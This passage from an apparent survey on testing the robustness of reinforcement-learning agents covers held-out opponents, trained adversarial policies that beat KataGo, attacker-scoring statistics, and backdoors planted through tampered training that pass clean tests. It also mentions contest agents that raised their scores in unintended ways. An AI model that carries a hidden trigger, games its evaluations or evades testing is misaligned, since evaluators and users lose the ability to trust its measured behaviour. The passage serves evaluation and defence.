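One of these faults, failing to deal with changing conditions, affected 36 of the papers at least partly. The other 30 either dealt with the problem or had a task in which it did not arise. The reviewers initially gave the same verdict on this fault for 79% of papers. In ambiguous cases they chose the milder verdict, so the count may be a little low.

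In addition, 38 of the papers did not examine how results varied across training runs. Readers of those papers could not have told a moderate fall in performance from noise, even if the papers had tested a second attacker. The survey excluded multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once, so its figures cannot be extended to research that trains attackers and defenders together.

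### Melting Pot

A benchmark can supply the unfamiliar opponents, so developers don't each have to write their own. The best-known example is Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Its games are set in small two-dimensional worlds where players might harvest apples, defend territory or cook together. Most games mix competition and cooperation, so the unfamiliar players are not always adversaries.

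In the Melting Pot benchmark, developers get unlimited access to the game, called the substrate, and may train their agents in any way they like. For the test, the organisers fill some of the places in the game with bots that the agents have never met. A substrate combined with a particular set of bots is called a scenario. The agents under test outnumber the bots in some scenarios and are the minority in others. They cannot learn during the test, and the score is their average return. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded version with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

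The 2021 results include a case where good training scores did not carry over to the test scenarios. It comes from a version of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is rewarded only if the other player also cooperates. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as agents that pursued their own reward. In the test scenarios, the group-reward agents fell closer to the level of random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and the bots exploited this.

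Melting Pot includes a baseline called an "exploiter", which trains directly on one test scenario for up to a billion steps. The benchmark rescales scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The random agent and the exploiter are meant to mark these two ends, so a weak exploiter makes every other agent's rescaled score look too high. Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than random play. In five of these, based on rock-paper-scissors, they replaced it with an exploiter that used a different learning algorithm and did well. In one cooking scenario, the random agent scored highest because it kept out of the way of the competent bots.

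In 2023, the organisers ran a contest on four of the substrates. As Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest*, teams could study 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 held-out ones. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best earlier baseline. The winning team wrote separate rules for each substrate and refined them based on how they scored, instead of using reinforcement learning.

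The organisers concluded that the leading entries had overfitted despite the held-out bots, partly because the final scenarios were more like the public ones than they had expected. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and badly on others. Some agents also raised their scores in ways the organisers had not wanted. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only outsider and then shared its territory.

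The average score may also hide how well an entry cooperates. In a later analysis, *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how well each entry handled demands of cooperation such as reciprocity or following a convention. The high-scoring entries did especially well where these demands were absent, and some lower-scoring entries appeared better at cooperating. The estimates are rough because few scenarios tested some of the demands, but they suggest that the contest partly rewarded a skill it was not meant to measure.

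The organisers applied the same approach to agents built on language models in a 2024 contest, described by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Teams again developed their agents on public scenarios and faced new ones in the evaluation. The five best entries then played one another, so each met opponents that rival teams had designed. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

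### What held-out opponents miss

An opponent is held out only as long as developers cannot use it to train or tune their agents. Melting Pot forbids training on the test scenarios, but developers can still fit an agent to them by repeatedly checking the agent's score. In the 2023 contest, 12 of the 51 final scenarios had been used in a ten-day practice phase, when teams saw their scores and could adjust their agents. Researchers also still compare new methods on the public suite. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025), for example, uses five of the suite's tasks. Later developers can take each published comparison as a hint about what works against these particular bots.

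Choosing among versions of an agent by their test scores inflates the winner's score, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good agents and scores each with a standard error of 6.3 points, the figure for KEEP. On average, the highest score will be about 12 points too high. Running the winner again with fresh random numbers removes this error, but not any advantage the winner has against those particular opponents. To remove that advantage as well, the evaluator needs to use opponents that played no part in the selection, and to replace them once their results have influenced development.

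An opponent that nobody has seen before is usually still fixed, so it will find an agent's worst weakness only by luck. In rock-paper-scissors, a handful of varied opponents would probably include one that favours scissors and exposes an agent that always plays paper. But even the four-state game in the previous section has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so a benchmark with a few hundred opponents could easily miss the one that beats a particular agent. An evaluator has a better chance of finding it by training a new attacker against the finished agent.

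## Training a new attacker against the finished agent

To train a new attacker, an evaluator uses reinforcement learning to look for an opponent that makes the finished agent fail. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the agent, with the settings it will have in deployment.
2. Decide how much the attacker can find out about the agent.
3. Reward the attacker when the agent fails.
4. Choose the attacker's starting point.
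5. Set a compute budget and a rule for stopping.
6. Repeat from different starting points, keep the attacker that does the most damage and score it again on fresh episodes.

With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the agent does. With grey-box access, it can also run the agent's network on any situation and read the output. White-box access adds the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The evaluator should give the attacker at least as much access as a real adversary could get. If anyone can buy or download the agent, an adversary can run a private copy, so a black-box test would be too lenient.

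### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues carried out such attacks in 2019 on simulated robots that other researchers had trained. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by playing against older versions of each other. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker, which earned a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. Attackers in earlier work altered an agent's sensor readings directly, but this blocker could influence the runner's readings only by moving its own body.

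An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes against the runner. The new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually failed to reach the line. The new blocker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million or more used to train the robots it attacked.

To find out why the attack worked, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's readings of its opponent at a typical starting position. The runner then beat the attacker in 99% of episodes, so the attacker had been winning through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way. But hiding the opponent made the runner do worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

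Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result either, because a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1% of episodes.

The attack was less successful in other games. In a sumo match, a fallen robot loses immediately, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One agent fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of the time against two other agents, less than the best ordinary opponents did, and it did poorly in a version with four-legged robots. These figures are for the best of five training runs against each agent. The weaker results might mean that some agents were robust, or that this way of training attackers was poorly suited to some games.

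### The original attack on KataGo

The robots played below human level, which might have made them easy targets. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position, suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before it moves, the program also searches ahead, trying out moves and replies. Each pass of this search, called a visit, follows a line of play to a new position and evaluates it. More visits make KataGo stronger but slower. At ten million visits, one move takes over an hour even on high-end home hardware.

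The attacker had grey-box access and searched with 600 visits a move, using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An attacker with random weights would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little, so the researchers first trained it against early versions that did not search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they switched it to a later version or gave KataGo more visits.

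Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass, by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used about 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

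A new attacker trained against this patched version found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

The circular attack also worked without the patch. It won 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits against the strongest KataGo network available, from June 2022. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, but each of these two settings had only 50 games, so the true figure at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

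The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ordinary matches would therefore not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a circular attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker, training it further from where it had stopped. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

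*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) tested this defence after more training, along with two other defences.

**Training on prepared positions.** KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on circular positions for a year and never lost to the original attacker. After fine-tuning with 8% of the compute the defence used, the attacker won 92% of games. Tseng and colleagues don't give a visit count for this figure, but their detailed results show that the fine-tuned attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

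Another attacker, trained from a point before the original had learned to make rings, found an unrelated weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the circular attacker's win rate fell to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker lost all 200 games at 512 visits. But another round of fine-tuning produced an attacker that made larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

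Tseng and colleagues started from the undefended 2022 network and ran nine rounds of attack and defence, alternately training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits, and the final network beat the attackers from all earlier rounds.

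The researchers then trained a ninth attacker against the final network, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained two attackers that had never played against the intermediate networks. One of these used less than 5% as much compute as the defended network and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the program misjudged large rings. A transformer lets every part of the board influence every other part directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional layers. A fine-tuned circular attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

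The table gives the attackers' win rates, with a dash where Tseng and colleagues list no figure. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the network it attacked.

| Network under attack | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original circular | – | 97% | – | 10% |
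| May 2023, prepared positions | Fine-tuned circular | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023, prepared positions | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023, prepared positions | Fine-tuned circular | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, prepared positions | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New, from an early start | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
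| Nine rounds | New, from the original attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned circular | – | – | 78% | 467% |

### What more search changes

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 or more visits per move. All the win rates in the table are therefore against very strong play, though the transformer program is weaker and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans.

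An attack's success can still depend on the number of visits. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, so an operator who cuts KataGo from 4,096 visits to 512 to save computing time should expect to lose most games against it.

More search does not remove every weakness. The ninth attacker trained against an agent using at most 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games when the agent used 65,536. An evaluator should therefore test at the settings planned for deployment, and test with more search before recommending it as a fix.

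### Old attackers and new ones

In the nine-round experiment, training KataGo to withstand the attackers took 282 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Making an agent safe from an existing attacker takes relatively little compute, so a good score against an old attacker may mean only that the agent has trained against it.

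The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. The 2025 paper reports that, after defensive training, successful attacks at the worst weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. The defence may still have greatly reduced the total number of successful attacks.

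Agents built on language models also tend to do worse against adaptive attacks than against a fixed set, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) and *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) both report.

### Newer KataGo networks

None of the attacks in the table targeted the larger networks that KataGo began using in May 2024 or the transformers that followed. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, according to the project's training log. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks, but its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so the ratings don't measure how well the transformers would play against a trained attacker.

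A network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers may help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated the original attack's success at 24% against such a network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, they measured this on 24 recorded games, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new network.

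In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), KataGo's creator, David Wu, said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of circular positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in so many ways that some combinations will still defeat the network.

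### Is a worst-case opponent realistic?

A developer might object that nobody will use thousands of GPU-days to beat one agent, so testing against such an opponent is too harsh. An attacker with unlimited resources could also win just by being the better player, which would not reveal any particular flaw.

Evaluators can answer much of this by reporting the compute used to train the attacker alongside its win rate. Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least compute that can produce an attacker with a given win rate, provided the attacker uses no more compute per move than the agent does. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on this figure, because somebody may later find one that takes less compute. In a symmetric game, an attacker could win half its games by repeating the agent's own training, so a 50% win rate never requires more than 100% of the agent's training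 compute. An attacker that wins 81% of games with 5% of that compute has found a way to win that takes much less training than learning to play well.

The percentage depends on which training it includes. The 5% compares 1,401 GPU-days for the attacker with 28,296 for the defended network, of which 21,681 went on KataGo's ordinary training before the nine rounds began. The attacker used 21% as much compute as the defence alone, which took the remaining 6,615 GPU-days. The transformer's attacker used 467% as much compute as the transformer if the total includes training the original circular attacker, but about 73% if it includes only the fine-tuning. The percentages also depend on estimates of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14% of that compute, and Tseng and colleagues put the same attack at 10%.

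It is therefore better to report GPU-days as well as percentages, and to list separately what the attacker inherited from earlier training. Evaluators should also state what access the attacker had and how many games it played, since a real adversary may find it harder to get a copy of the agent than computing time.

The compute needed to train an attacker measures how hard a weakness is to find for the first time. Using the weakness afterwards can take almost no compute, so a high training requirement protects an agent only until somebody trains a successful attacker and publishes the method. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the circular attack from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

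The objection is stronger when an agent's likely adversaries cannot obtain a copy of it or practise against it. Scores against held-out opponents may then better predict how the agent will perform in deployment, and the trained attacker's result shows how much worse it could perform if a copy leaked.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An agent's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent that is worst for it. Let v be the value of the game, which is the agent's expected return if both sides play perfectly, and let μ̂ be the attacker that the evaluator has trained:

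exploitability of π = v − min_μ V(π, μ) ≥ v − V(π, μ̂)

The inequality holds because the trained attacker can't do more damage than the worst possible opponent. If both players take each colour equally often, the value of Go is a win rate of 50%. KataGo won about 3% of games against the original circular attacker at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting was at least 47 percentage points. If KataGo had won every game, the bound would have been negative, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about the worst case.

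Playing more games against one attacker gives a more precise estimate of that attacker's win rate, but doesn't show how the agent would do against a different one. The gift attacker lost 200 out of 200 games to the May 2024 network, which is good evidence that its true win rate was below about 1.5%. Yet a different attacker won most of its games against the same network.

An attacker can fail because its training got stuck on a weak strategy, even if the agent can be beaten. In the fifth, sixth and eighth of the nine rounds, the new attackers did poorly once KataGo used 16 visits or more. An evaluator who saw only those results might have wrongly declared the networks robust, since the ninth attacker later beat all three at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had probably settled on the first approach that worked a little and never got past it.

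Small choices in the set-up can cause this. In the fourth round, the researchers moved the attacker too soon to playing KataGo with 64 visits, and it won only 3% of games. The attacker made better progress after they restarted it against KataGo with 4 visits. The gift attacker learned at one point to drag games out to the move limit, where the scoring might favour it. The researchers stopped this by penalising such games more than an ordinary loss. In some runs, an attacker did well in training but much worse in the final test because KataGo's settings differed between the two. This is why the first step of the procedure fixes the agent's settings as well as its policy.

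Training can also end too early. The original circular attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo used a great deal of search. If training had ended before then, the researchers might have concluded that KataGo was safe. The attacker that won 4% of games at 4,096 visits had stopped improving when its training ended, and Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to make a similar jump. A flat learning curve is therefore a poor reason to stop. It is safer to set the compute budget in advance, stop early only if the attacker reaches a target win rate, and publish the whole curve.

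Evaluators can check their method by first running it on an agent with a known weakness, such as the 2022 KataGo network. If the attack fails there on the same budget, its failure against a new agent is very little evidence that the new agent is robust. If money is short, evaluators can also search for situations that the agent handles badly without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, and contrasts its speed with the expense of the KataGo attacks.

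Even a successful attacker usually exposes only one weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the Go experiments, KataGo's developer explains that once an attacker has found a weakness that works, there is little pressure on it to find another. Starting the attacker's training from different points can help, as it did with the gift attack, but doesn't guarantee variety. The attacker that won 81% of games began from the same early starting point as the gift attacker but learned to capture rings.

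## Scoring an agent against many attackers and reporting the result

A single trained attacker may get stuck or find only one weakness, so evaluators have good reason to train many. They then have a long list of returns for each agent and usually need to reduce it to one number. The attackers they choose and the way they summarise the returns can both change which agent scores best.

### The 432-attacker experiment

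In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied both choices on simulated robots that learn to run or hop. At every step, their attackers change each of the robot's sensor readings by up to a set limit to make the robot choose bad movements.

One kind of attacker, PA-AD, is a reinforcement learning agent. It learns which movement would do the robot most harm in each situation, then calculates a small change in the readings that pushes the robot towards that movement. How well it learns depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. The researchers tried six learning rates for each of the attacker's two networks and two or three values for each of three other settings. They trained one attacker with each of the 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations.

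They trained agents with six different defences and ran all 432 combinations against each. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of combinations, about 22. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of combinations on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four combinations in common would score 4/40, or 0.1.

Settings that produced a strong attacker against one defence often produced a weak one against another. An evaluator who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses the settings on the next may therefore overestimate the second agent's robustness. Some of the mismatch could be due to chance, because training an attacker twice with the same settings can give different results. Comparing two sweeps against the same defence would show how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

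### Four ways to summarise the returns

Sort an agent's returns against n attackers from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. The usual summaries are:

- **Mean:** the sum of the returns divided by n.
- **Median:** the middle return, or the average of the middle two if n is even.
- **Minimum:** x₁, the return against the most damaging attacker.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average over the worst share α of attackers. If k = αn is a whole number, CVaR_α = (x₁ + … + x_k)/k.

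CVaR equals the mean when α is 1 and the minimum when α is 1/n.

The following returns, for two agents and ten attackers, are invented.

| Attacker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 92 | 95 | 8 | 90 | 93 | 88 | 20 | 94 | 91 | 89 |
| Agent B | 74 | 70 | 76 | 54 | 71 | 78 | 72 | 68 | 62 | 75 |

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
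| Mean | 76 | 70 |
| Median | 90.5 | 71.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 14 | 58 |
| Minimum | 8 | 54 |

Agent A has the higher mean and median, but two attackers make it fail almost completely. An evaluator who tried only three of the ten attackers, chosen at random, would miss both 47% of the time, and in those cases Agent A would lead on all four measures.

Weak attackers can distort the result too. Suppose the evaluator adds ten attackers whose training failed, and A scores 95 against each of them. A's mean rises to 85.5. Its CVaR rises from 14 to about 51, because the worst 20% now covers four attackers instead of two. Only the minimum stays the same. The 20% in CVaR is therefore 20% of the attackers the evaluator happened to train, which may be very different from the attacks the agent will meet.

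As with the two MiniCAGE intruders, a mean weighted by how often each attack occurs is useful only if adversaries can't study the agent. If they can, the minimum matters most. But the minimum depends on a single attacker, whose result may be partly luck, and it tends to fall as the evaluator tries more attackers, so a minimum over 30 attackers is not comparable with one over 2,000. CVaR depends less on any one result. Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger α where performance against a broader set of attacks also matters.

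The same disagreements appear in real results. Andam and colleagues ranked five agents by their returns against the 432 attackers. The agent they consider most robust had no catastrophic returns, but another agent, which had some, ranked first by both mean and median.

On a walking robot called Walker2d, the ranking of two defences by CVaR depends on α. SA-Reg penalises a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its readings. Advis, the researchers' own method, estimates the worst-case return from ordinary training episodes and trains the agent to improve it. Advis has the higher CVaR for α up to 0.02, and SA-Reg does above that.

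Even the minimum score across attackers can hide failures if the evaluator has already averaged over episodes. Andam and colleagues ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes and recorded the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. A robot that fell over in a fifth of its episodes could therefore score as well as one that never fell.

### Which attackers to include

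For their main results, Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 attackers. They say earlier papers used between 30 and 216. They trained each PA-AD combination three times, which gave 1,296 of the attackers. Another 600 were SA-RL attackers, which learn the changes to the readings directly. The remaining 432 were Robust SARSA attackers, which learn to estimate how good each action is for the agent and steer it towards poor ones.

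Using several kinds of attacker made a large difference on Walker2d. The table gives the lowest return against each kind.

| Defence | SA-RL | PA-AD | Robust SARSA | Lowest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 2,155 | 3,620 | 3,190 | 2,155 |

PA-ATLA would have ranked first if the test had used only SA-RL or only PA-AD. It trains its agents against PA-AD attackers, which may help explain why it does better against those attackers than against Robust SARSA.

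A companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), uses the same number and kinds of attackers and also reports the lowest return. The two papers give identical scores for the defences they share, so readers can compare their other scores too. On Walker2d, adding SA-Reg's penalty to the WocaR-RL defence raised its lowest return from 185 to 4,444, about twice that of Advis. The first paper had compared Advis only with defences used on their own.

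Other researchers use far fewer attackers. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze each trained agent and trained one attacker against it to push on the robot's body with limited force. They reported the average return over five training runs. This attacker adapts to the agent, but if its training got stuck, the agent's worst-case return could be much lower than the reported average. They also left out the agent trained without an adversary because it has no adversarial component, but an attacker can train against any frozen policy. Without this baseline, readers can't tell how much adversarial training helped.

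Researchers should also check that they label the spread correctly. Their table gives one earlier method's return as 107 ± 183 and labels 183 a standard error, but it is probably a standard deviation. Rewards on that task are never negative, and the standard error of five non-negative numbers cannot exceed their mean.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library with three preset attacks. These use the policy's gradients, which measure how its output changes with each reading. The attacks therefore respond to the particular agent but, unlike PA-AD, don't learn a strategy for the whole episode. The strongest attack again depended on the agent. In a moon-landing task, a ten-step attack cut the score of an agent trained with SAC to 0.59 of its unattacked level, while a one-step attack cut it only to 0.97. Against an agent trained with DQN, the one-step attack did more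 damage than the ten-step attack.

The library's main score is the area under the curve of return against perturbation size, divided by the unattacked result. An agent that performs normally up to a perturbation of 0.025 but earns nothing at the largest size tested, 0.05, would still score about 0.75. One weak agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 without any defence, as if attacks had improved it. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not real robustness, because small perturbations sometimes act like helpful noise for a poor policy. Reporting the unattacked return alongside the ratio would help readers spot such cases.

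The strength of the test attacks also matters. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained at one attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Testing at a single strength can therefore favour one agent unintentionally. In Andam and colleagues' tests on a hopping robot, Advis scored 640 points more than SA-Reg when attackers could change readings by up to 0.05, but only 37 points more when the limit was 0.1.

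Averaging over strengths can hide how the gap between methods changes as conditions get harsher. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 training methods under 220 preset changes, such as stronger or weaker gravity. Its overall score averages results within each type of change, then within each task, then across tasks. Methods designed for robustness led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but by 5.1 under the most severe.

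### What a large test costs

According to Andam and colleagues' companion paper, the 2,328 attackers need about 1,382 CPU-hours for one agent on one robot. Testing eight defences on three robots took about 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the tests used to select the agents. Each PA-AD or SA-RL attacker trained for two million steps, as many as the agent itself. The attackers for one agent trained for about 4.2 billion steps in total, roughly 2,000 times as many as the agent.

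This is feasible because the robots' policies are very small networks. Some of the attackers against KataGo took over a thousand GPU-days each to train, so a sweep of this size against a Go program would be impractical.

A random sample of attacker settings may find an attacker nearly as strong as the strongest one in the full grid. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random combinations of settings for Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA. None beat the strongest attacker from the full grid, but larger samples came closer to it. This experiment covered only one kind of attacker and one defence. Given the Walker2d results, an evaluator with a small budget should probably try several kinds of attacker before searching any one thoroughly.

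### Selecting an agent and scoring it on the same attackers

In both papers, Andam and colleagues trained many versions of each defence and discarded those that did badly without an attack. They tested the rest against a small set of attackers, 20 in one paper and 40 in the other, and dropped the weakest agents. They then ran the full set of attackers against the remaining agents and reported the best result, so they used the same scores to select the agent and to measure its robustness.

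As in the earlier example of 20 equally good agents, the winner's score will on average be too high. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this error maximisation bias. Trained attackers add another source of luck, because an agent can win if the attackers trained against it happened to be weak. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of runs behind each estimate. The bias can favour a method with more settings to choose from. By the ranges that Andam and colleagues list, Advis had at least 90 combinations of settings and a rival defence, Radial, had at most 72. That difference probably has only a small effect, but Advis's lead over Radial on one of the robots is also small, at 4,111 to 4,028.

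Here, scoring the selected agent again with fresh random numbers means training new attackers as well as running new episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this discards the data used for the selection and that the selected agent may not be the best one, so the new score can understate how well the training method performs. This bias matters when comparing training methods, but much less when deciding whether to release an agent, because the new score is for the agent that would be released.

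As with held-out opponents, the evaluator can keep one kind of attacker, such as Robust SARSA, out of the selection and use it only for the final score.

### What a result should state

The table lists what readers need to know to interpret a robustness score, with the Advis result on Walker2d as an example.

| Item | Advis on Walker2d |
|---|---|
| Training adversaries | None; Advis estimates worst-case returns from ordinary episodes |
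| Test adversaries | PA-AD, SA-RL and Robust SARSA, changing each reading by at most 0.05 |
| Whether they adapted to the agent | Yes; each attacker trained against the finished agent |
| Their compute | About 1,382 CPU-hours |
| Number tried | 2,328, also used to select the agent |
| Spread | Lowest return 2,155, with a standard deviation of 1,463 across episodes; 4,627 without an attack |
| Held constant | The robot's body, the physics, the motors and the reward |

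A report should list the training and test adversaries separately because they can differ completely. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with over sixty tasks, includes models that were trained under attack and then tested without an attack.

Chen and colleagues offer a useful format for describing the test adversaries. They specify each change by where it enters, what it alters, how it is generated, how large it is, how often it is redrawn, any schedule it follows and its random seed. An evaluator using trained attackers should add the attackers' settings and the ranges searched.

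The last row matters because an agent that is robust to one change may not be robust to several at once. Chen and colleagues tested two of their strongest methods against changes to the physics combined with others, such as delays or sensor noise. Both methods fell below half their normal score, and the combination lowered their scores more than any of the changes did alone.

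## How a tampered simulator or training partner produces an agent that passes clean tests

An adversary with some influence over an agent's training can create a new weakness, while an attacker that trains against a finished agent can only use weaknesses the agent already has. During training, the adversary links a trigger to a behaviour it has chosen. It does nothing during testing, then presents the trigger after release.

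*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes training such an agent to play Boxing, an Atari game in which two players score points by landing punches. The agent read the game as a short list of numbers, such as the players' positions and scores, and the trigger was a fixed change to those numbers. Ten copies of the game ran in parallel during training. Eight were normal, and the other two had the trigger and rewards of the opposite sign, so the agent did best there by losing.

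The finished agent averaged 52.22 points over 100 clean games and −62.69 over 100 games with the trigger. If an adversary showed it the trigger throughout deployment, the deployment gap would be about 115 points.

### The two aims of a backdoor

Rathbun and colleagues state formally what the adversary wants. Let π⁺ be the policy that comes out of the tampered training, and π a policy that the same algorithm produces without tampering. Write a⁺ for the action the adversary has chosen and δ(s) for state s with the trigger added. The adversary tries to make both of these as small as possible:

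attack error = average over s of [1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))]

clean difference = average over s of |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)|

Here V(π, s) is the expected return of policy π on the original task, starting from state s. The attack error is zero if the agent always takes the attacker's chosen action when it sees the trigger. The clean difference is zero if the agent does exactly as well as an untampered one when the trigger is absent. For robots, whose actions are quantities such as motor forces, the attack error is the distance between the agent's action and the attacker's chosen one.

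A clean test estimates the return of π⁺ on the original task. Under the second aim, that return stays at its normal level, so the adversary could replace a harmless a⁺ with a catastrophic one without changing the clean score. The score therefore gives no upper bound on the damage. A clean test is also unlikely to include the trigger by chance. If the trigger appeared in one episode in a million, a test of 10,000 episodes would miss it 99% of the time.

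An evaluator also rarely has an untampered agent for comparison. If developers train 20 candidates in the same tampered simulator, all 20 may have the backdoor, including the one that scores best on clean tests. However, two policies can earn equal returns and still behave differently, and methods for detecting backdoors can use those differences.

### Control of rewards and training data

In early attacks, the adversary had a great deal of access, including the power to change the agent's rewards, so it could reward the agent for taking an action the adversary had chosen. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes one such attack. When Rathbun and colleagues tested it on four Atari games, the agents took the chosen action every time they saw the trigger.

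The false rewards in this approach can become very large, and *SleeperNets* acknowledges that a developer who scans for outliers may notice them. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, add that such attacks fail when rewards must stay within the task's normal range.

A backdoor can be useful even to an intruder with extensive access to the training. The intruder might have access to the training machine for a week, while the agent stays in use for years. After that week, the intruder needs only a way to show the agent the trigger. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *Fox in the Henhouse* when they argue that anybody with so much access would have no need for a backdoor.

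### A simulator that never touches the rewards

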